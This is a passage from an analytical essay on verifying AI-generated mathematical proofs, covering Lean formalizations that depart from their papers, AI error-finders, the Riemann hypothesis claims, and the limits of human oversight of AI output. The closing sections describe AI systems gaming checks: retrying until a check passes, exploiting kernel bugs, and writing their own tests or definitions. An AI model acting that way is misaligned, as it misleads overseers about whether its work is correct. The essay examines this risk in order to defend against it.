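  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg _)
```

Lean accepts this because x + 1 is nonnegative and so is any square. The written proof is still wrong, even though the theorem is now certain.

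A research paper can also differ from the code meant to formalize it. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the code and the paper differ.

One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of another function, F. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The function is a sum of waves, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid, and the bound holds if the sizes of the waves have a finite sum. With four extra derivatives, the wave for a point at distance r from the centre of the grid has size at most about 1/r³. The number of points near that distance is roughly proportional to r, so their waves together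 contribute at most about 1/r², which has a finite sum over r. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate with 1/r⁴, which requires another derivative.

The paper's version of this estimate looks fine, but the Lean code is no evidence for it. The code proves a weaker lemma that is still strong enough for the main theorem.

The other example is a bound on a pressure term. The paper's bound depends on the size of a velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that velocity changes from place to place, and it doesn't imply the paper's bound. The paper's proof cites a theorem from the literature, whereas the Lean proof takes a longer route that needs only an easier case of that theorem.

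Mismatches like these arise naturally because an AI system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising the Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. The system isn't rewarded for staying close to the text, and if the text contains a mistake, it has to depart from it to succeed. The code is therefore most likely to prove the theorem in some other way for the papers that most need checking.

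Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder, in general, than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result probably matters little for typical papers, whose authors can explain what they meant. ChatGPT took a little over three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches when asked about a particular lemma, but checking its answers by hand was slow. Asking an AI system to list every departure from the text therefore seems worthwhile, even if nobody can guarantee that the list is complete.

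Translating a proof from code into prose has the opposite problem. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The November 22 draft reduces the theorem to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Lean's kernel has checked the whole argument, but a reader can't yet follow all of it in the guide.

### Masullo's draft

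On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft of a human-written proof by Alessandro Masullo also appeared. Masullo had worked on it for twelve years. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). He wrote that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been studying it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to spend another year polishing the text and showing it to more experts.

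The draft starts from a known formula that relates prime numbers to the zeros of the zeta function. In 1998 Alain Connes interpreted a version of it for finitely many primes. According to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news article, Masullo tries to extend this to all primes. In the last step, he measures functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the line with real part ½ affect the formula. He then makes the strip as narrow as he likes. A sceptical referee would probably check this step first, because zeros anywhere affect the usual version of the formula.

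About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note, quoted by Torres, that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. At the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers, one person would need between six weeks and nearly two years of full-time work to referee 940 pages.

This was very fast, but it isn't clear that the AI models found anything new. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), another Chinese news report, Masullo and Conrad already knew about some scattered gaps and had hoped to fill them during the extra year. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that several people had sent in AI analyses pointing to "serious" errors. Persiflage doubted the proof for other reasons but didn't take these analyses at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that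 are easy to fix.

The objections don't seem to have led to a verdict. Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof, according to IANS (2026). *Riemann Hypothesis* (Number 10, 2026), a blog post, quotes Conrad describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 25 Masullo himself regarded it as far from ready and acknowledged a number of problems. Nobody seems to have said publicly which objections are fatal, which are repairable and which are mistaken, and sorting them takes an expert much longer than eight hours.

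### How many errors AI systems find

An error-finder can miss a wrong proof or raise a false alarm about a correct one. It can easily avoid either failure alone by rejecting or accepting every proof, so a useful test has to measure both. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) set a limit on false alarms and measure how many wrong proofs a system catches within that limit.

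Their own system, OSVerify, has two stages. The first splits a proof into pieces and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each piece. The second checks each suspected error separately to determine whether it is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. This second stage is meant to prevent the kind of false alarm Persiflage complains about. It works fairly well because judging one suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof. On research problems, the same model had a 68% chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad item above a good one when judging whole proofs, and a 90% chance when judging suspected errors.

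The researchers tested the system on proofs that people had already sorted into valid and invalid, without giving it model answers or a proof assistant. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones:

| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify (competition-level) | First Proof (research-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 54% | 0% |
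| 16 judgements, combined by voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The zeros mean that a single judgement raised too many false alarms to meet the limit. All these figures are for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. Today's best models would probably do better. However, the researchers chose the cut-off for rejecting a proof using the same proofs they tested it on, so the results are somewhat better than they would be in practice.

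Even the best method missed 38% of the wrong research-level proofs. This is far from certification, but it can save experts a lot of reading. Suppose that a share p of the proofs waiting for review is valid, and that the system catches a share c of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the valid ones. For each valid proof that gets through, an expert has to read

> 1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

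proofs on average. If one in ten is valid, the expert reads ten without a filter, about seven with voting, and about five with the untrained OSVerify. The price is that one valid proof in 20 is lost.

A 5% false-alarm rate is more of a nuisance when most of the proofs are sound. Suppose one paper in 15 has a serious mistake, about the rate of noteworthy problems estimated earlier for articles in the classification of finite simple groups. Among 1,500 papers, 100 would have a serious mistake, and OSVerify would catch 58 of them. It would also reject 70 of the 1,400 sound papers. More than half of its 128 rejections would be false alarms, and the authors or referees would have to work out which ones.

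### More errors, or the same errors sooner?

The reports on Masullo's draft are mainly evidence of speed. Other work gives better evidence that AI systems also catch errors people would otherwise have missed. Nie, Ye and colleagues used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision. Because every preprint had mistakes, this review can't show how the system behaves on a correct paper. The system also found errors in papers that leading journals had already published, and their authors made revisions.

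Another case is a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. (One of the paper's authors also worked on OSVerify, so this was not an outside test.)

Repeating a similar check, even twelve times, has limited value. In the experiments, voting improved the results at first, but the gains levelled off as the number of judgements rose towards 64. The same model kept missing the same errors, just as referees with similar habits would. OSVerify gained more by making the model examine each piece of the proof separately.

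This is also the best reason to expect AI systems to raise the share of errors caught. Referees skip passages that look routine or come from a trusted author, and in the earlier calculation even twelve referees left all 20 errors in the passages that none of them read. A system that caught 60% of those would leave 8. (The benchmarks count wrong proofs, not individual errors, so the 60% is only a guess.)

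It is unknown how much of this gain journals would get. Researchers could test this by asking referees to check real papers with known errors, giving half the referees an AI system, and comparing the errors each group finds. The result would depend partly on whether referees with the AI system still read as carefully as they would without it. In the research-level test, the AI check missed about four in ten wrong proofs, so a referee who skips a passage because the system found nothing wrong could miss an error.

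## Assurance and understanding: what the cases show about checking AI

Days after the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett (2026) quotes him in *After the heroes*, an essay on what mathematicians are for. Buzzard was describing a lack of understanding, not doubting the theorem. A formal proof that nobody has read establishes that a theorem is true without giving mathematicians the explanation they usually get from reading a traditional proof.

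Much of the argument about such proofs concerns what kind of knowledge a proof must provide. The more practical question for people who oversee AI systems is whether they can rely on work they haven't read. In mathematics they often can, but for reasons that don't apply to most AI output.

### Believing a proof that nobody has read

Thomas Hales took the boldest position. When his team finished Flyspeck in 2014, he told New Scientist that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process" and that their opinion about correctness "no longer matters". He had good reason, since twelve referees had run out of energy checking his proof. Fatigue doesn't affect a proof-checking kernel, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

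In the blog post *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?*, a philosopher objects that only a person can judge whether a formal proof is faithful to the informal one. This matters only for certifying the original text, since anyone who just wants to rely on the theorem needs to check only that the formal statement matches the informal one. Hales was therefore right about the steps of a proof, though people still have to judge the statement and whether the result is worth publishing. According to André Joyal, quoted in Lehalle's *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026), Vladimir Voevodsky looked forward to a time when referees would only have to decide whether a result was interesting.

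The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof nobody can survey gives a different kind of knowledge. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, can in principle be formalized, and can be surveyed, meaning that people can read through it and check it. Nobody could check the computer's part of the four-colour proof in a lifetime. People who believe the theorem therefore rely on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as a scientist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first that mathematicians knew partly from experience.

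Tymoczko argued that the grounds for believing the four-colour theorem are partly empirical. This is a good description of how people now know that the theorem is true, but it isn't obviously a weakness. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician's proof is too complicated for me to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Detlefsen and Luker pointed out that calculations by people also have an empirical side. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko about the theorem, but thought that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

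The history of the theorem supports Prawitz. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, recalls that Appel and Haken's proof also required people to examine about ten thousand cases by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and "nobody seemed bothered" about errors in it, though the joke about people under 40 suggests that some younger mathematicians were. John McCarthy, in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), wanted more use of the computer. He wanted a program with a machine-checked proof that the theorem is true whenever the program outputs yes. Verified kernels such as con-leche now come close to this for any theorem with a Lean proof.

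De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on testimony. In principle, a mathematician can check every step alone. For this to work, a proof has to be intelligible and experts have to be able to share its ideas. They object that seventeen million lines of Lean that nobody understands don't meet this standard.

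Nobody could check those lines without software, but anyone with a big enough computer can run an independent kernel, which is closer to checking a proof than to taking someone's word for it. A mathematician who cited the classification of finite simple groups in 1990 relied far more on testimony, and the testimony about the quasithin case was wrong. The phrase "empty triumph" is also too strong, because every result that number theorists had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now holds without that assumption.

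De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argue that confidence in a theorem comes from a community. They describe a proof as a message that colleagues put in their own words, generalize, use in other proofs and connect with other fields, becoming more confident in the theorem as they do so. They say nobody can do this with a long formal verification, so people have to believe it blindly or not at all.

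This is a convincing account of how mathematicians came to trust long proofs before there were good proof assistants. But a community can do the same with a proof checker. People have read Lean's kernel, rewritten it in other languages, attacked it (the Collatz "disproof" exposed a bug) and repaired it. They have also used and corrected the definitions in mathlib for years. Thousands of proofs share the kernel and the definitions, so the community doesn't have to repeat the process for each proof.

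### Why people still want to understand

The geometer Pierre Deligne told Scientific American (1993) that he didn't believe in proofs done by computer: "I believe in a proof if I understand it, if it's clear." He accepted that people make mistakes but thought a computer's mistakes were much harder to find. This was a fair criticism of the computer proofs of the time, which relied on special-purpose programs with no kernel to check them.

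Deligne's standard keeps some advantages even as software improves. Someone who understands a proof can see which hypotheses it needs, where else its methods would work, and what a stronger theorem would require. In the same article, Ronald Graham of Bell Laboratories said it would be "very discouraging" to ask a computer whether the Riemann hypothesis was correct and be told that it was true but that he wouldn't be able to understand the proof.

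In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston thought the four-colour controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly, not by the number of theorems. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* puts more weight on a reliable written record. Proof assistants make it easier to satisfy both sides, because a formal proof can provide reliability while people write the explanation.

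Secco and Pereira describe Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if somebody can check each step, and globally surveyable if somebody can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. A kernel checks the steps better than any person can. Deligne and Thurston wanted the global understanding, which running the kernel again doesn't provide.

Tao calls absorbing a proven result "digestion". After someone has solved a problem and verified the solution, people still have to explain the proof clearly, accept the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up solving and verifying much more than the later steps, so Tao expects undigested results to pile up. He thinks authors should publish a result only if they can give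 a clear, expert-level talk about it.

Tao's rule would help journals by cutting the number of papers that referees have to read, but it is too strict as a test of what people may rely on. AI may also help people digest proofs faster. McBurnett reports that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, with Claude drafting, has produced a readable 73-page account of the Riemann proof that identifies which steps are taken on trust. At an hour a page, someone could study it in two weeks.

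### Does checking speed limit the oversight of AI?

The experience with long proofs suggests a simple argument for pessimism about overseeing AI:

1. People check long arguments slowly and incompletely.
2. AI systems produce arguments that are too long for people to read.
3. What people cannot read, they cannot certify.

It would follow that people can't certify a large and growing share of what AI systems produce.

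#### People check slowly and incompletely

This is true of people working without AI. The referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up after four years, and a flaw in the classification went unnoticed for forty years. Even a strong motive to find an error may not be enough. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. The evidence favoured the American result only after another group produced a third proof.

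Long texts quickly exceed what anyone can read. The written version of the Riemann proof has 60,000 pages. At one page an hour, that is 60,000 hours, or 30 work-years of 2,000 hours. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Work-years for 60,000 pages |
|---|---|
| Two minutes a page, about the speed of reading a novel | 1 |
| 15 minutes a page, the editors' lowest figure | 7.5 |
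| One hour a page | 30 |
| Four hours a page, the editors' highest figure | 120 |
| One hour a page, with seven readers for every page | 210 |

The last row applies when the goal is to be fairly sure that no serious problem remains. Suppose the text has one serious problem every 440 pages, like the published proof of the classification, and each reader independently catches 70% of them. The text would start with about 136 problems, and it would take seven readers to have at least a 95% chance of catching them all.

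Estimates like this often confuse reading with checking. The Wilson Quarterly's *Monster Math* quotes Ian Stewart's estimate that it would take about 30 years "merely to read" Hales's proof, and compares the proof's length to 10,000 novels. That allows six hours per novel, which is enough time to read a novel but not to check a proof of the same length.

Thirty people could get through the 60,000 pages in a year, but only with the weaknesses of divided checking.

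People who use AI can check proofs much faster. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents had formalized Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft in Lean by November 30, ten days after it appeared. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole claim rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. These findings are much more definite than the scattered objections of the first day, and they show that human reading speed doesn't have to limit how fast a proof is checked, even when a person wrote it.

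#### AI arguments are too long to read

Some proofs have to be long, but the first version of a proof is often much longer than it needs to be. Luke Sernau's rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less than a fiftieth as long as the original. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that on the day of the announcement, five mathematicians posted a short version of the disproof that they had checked themselves.

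A long proof may not have a shorter version, and AI systems may not look for one if it exists. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that nothing in their training favours legible proofs over illegible ones, because the most important reward is for passing the proof checker. An AI proof may also be harder to read than a human proof of the same length. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI-generated and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* are more likely to diverge when the proofs are more complex.

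The total amount of text is a bigger problem than the length of any one proof. If the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October average 30 pages (a guess), reading them at an hour a page would take one person 11 years of full-time work. Lehalle says that automated submissions have overwhelmed journals and that several have stopped evaluating new manuscripts.

#### What people cannot read, they cannot certify

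Formal proof shows that this premise is not true in general. The Lean and mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis without reading the proof. They could do this because the kernel is small enough for people to examine and the statement is short enough to read.

These two conditions greatly reduce how much a person has to read. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for the ten results that OpenAI published in August. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. Judging by the length of lines in one of the files, the statements come to about 1,700 lines. A person reading one line a minute would need 28 hours for the statements and more than five years for the proofs.

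But a statement has to be short even when its length includes every definition that experts have not already checked. The August statements import all of mathlib but still introduce 218 definitions of their own. One result is a counterexample to Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Its statement is only 223 lines long, but 22 of its definitions are new. A critic claimed that the groups in the proof didn't meet one of the conjecture's conditions, others disagreed, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. In its own records, OpenAI described the code as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a specialist had read the 223 lines and publicly explained what they mean.

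They conclude that machine checking moves the work of verification to the statement without reducing the total. That seems exaggerated, since an expert can read 223 lines in an afternoon, even if judging the definitions takes days. They are right that people lose something, though. A referee who works through a proof has to understand the objects in it, and so is likely to notice anything odd in the theorem. Someone who reads only the statement doesn't get this check.

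Kallel and El Louadi also use an argument from the philosopher James Fetzer to claim that no software could ever check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. Comparing the two mechanically would require a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to ask whether that version was faithful. The argument shows that no derivation can settle the match, but not that only a person can judge it. A language model could become very good at predicting what experts would say, though its prediction would be fallible evidence rather than proof.

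### Work with no kernel and no short statement

Most AI work isn't a theorem. A plan, a research claim or an ordinary program usually has no equivalent of the formal statement to be proved or the kernel that checks the proof.

Programs come closest, because we can sometimes specify precisely what they should do. Suppose we want a program that sorts lists of numbers. If we require only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. We also have to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. These two conditions completely specify what the program should return, and they stay short however long the program is.

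Real systems are rarely like this. De Millo and colleagues cite the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications for such systems are often about as long as the programs and can change daily, so reading the specification saves people very little. It may also omit some of what users care about. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who gets the message "VERIFIED" and knows that the program is provably correct, but not whether it is safe or how it behaves outside the conditions it was designed for.

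They were wrong to say that this message would never appear for a complex program, and they underestimated how useful an unread verification could be. Their point about specifications has held up much better. Kallel and El Louadi make the same point about cryptography, where a proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes the security that people want.

A research claim also depends on what happened in the world. Software can check a paper's statistics, but it can't establish from them that somebody calibrated the instrument or reported the failed experiments. Repeating the experiment is a better check, but it can cost as much as the original work. A computer can confirm that a plan's budget adds up and that no two tasks need the same machine at once, but it can't prove that customers will buy the product.

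So for this kind of work the third premise is close to true, and the argument from checking speed has force. But it concerns certification, and people seldom certify plans or programs. De Millo and colleagues point out that engineers build reliable bridges without proving them perfect. People can test a program on cases its author hasn't seen, try a plan on a small scale, and avoid steps they can't undo. These methods give less assurance than a kernel. They also take time, and for a plan that runs for years the evidence may come too late.

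It helps to make parts of the work checkable. Someone can write a short specification for the most dangerous part of a program, such as which files it may delete, even if nobody can specify the rest. Kallel and El Louadi recommend assigning named people to review specifications and setting aside time for it, because otherwise nobody will do it. This is sensible advice, especially where the result of an automatic check could lead everyone to assume that somebody has done the rest of the checking.

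### Errors shaped to pass a check

The main theorems of long human proofs have nearly always turned out to be true, which is some reassurance. The mathematicians made honest mistakes, which they would have corrected if they had noticed them. An AI system may produce another kind of error, which survives because it passes the check. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and says that generative AI is "unusually good at finding the gap" between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

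This doesn't require any intention to deceive. Suppose that a share p of a system's attempts are correct, that correct attempts always pass, and that the check misses a share q of the wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until an attempt passes, the chance that the accepted attempt is wrong is

> (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

If a check misses one wrong attempt in ten and 90% of the attempts are correct, only about 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 1% of the attempts are correct, about 91% of the accepted ones are wrong. The same check therefore accepts mostly convincing mistakes on the harder problem. Training a system against the check can make this worse by also increasing the share of wrong attempts that the check misses.

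Such errors are worse for a human reader than honest mistakes. Referees save time by slowing down where something looks suspicious, and selection removes the errors that look suspicious. Tao points out that human authors also leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to pay attention. A polished AI text may have none. Readers also have less reason to expect the conclusion to be true if the argument is wrong. Experts had independent grounds for believing the Kepler conjecture, but there may be no such grounds for a claim that an AI system reports because it was the one that passed out of a thousand it tried.

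A kernel is much more reliable because q, the rate at which it accepts wrong proofs, is tiny. If it accepted one wrong proof in a billion, then even with 1% of attempts correct, only about one accepted proof in ten million would be wrong. But a rate measured on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how often the kernel would accept wrong proofs from a system that searches for bugs like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Fixing a kernel bug does stop every false proof that relies on it, whereas people have to find honest errors one at a time.

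The best protection is to keep the check independent of the work. De Millo and colleagues wrote in 1979 that verifying a program has value only if the specification and the program "are independently derived". The Riemann proof met this condition because mathlib already contained the definition of the zeta function. An AI system that writes both a theorem's definitions and its proof doesn't meet it, and neither does one that chooses the tests for its own code. If a company trains a model to satisfy an automated reviewer, it needs another reviewer that misses different errors and whose verdicts aren't used in the training.
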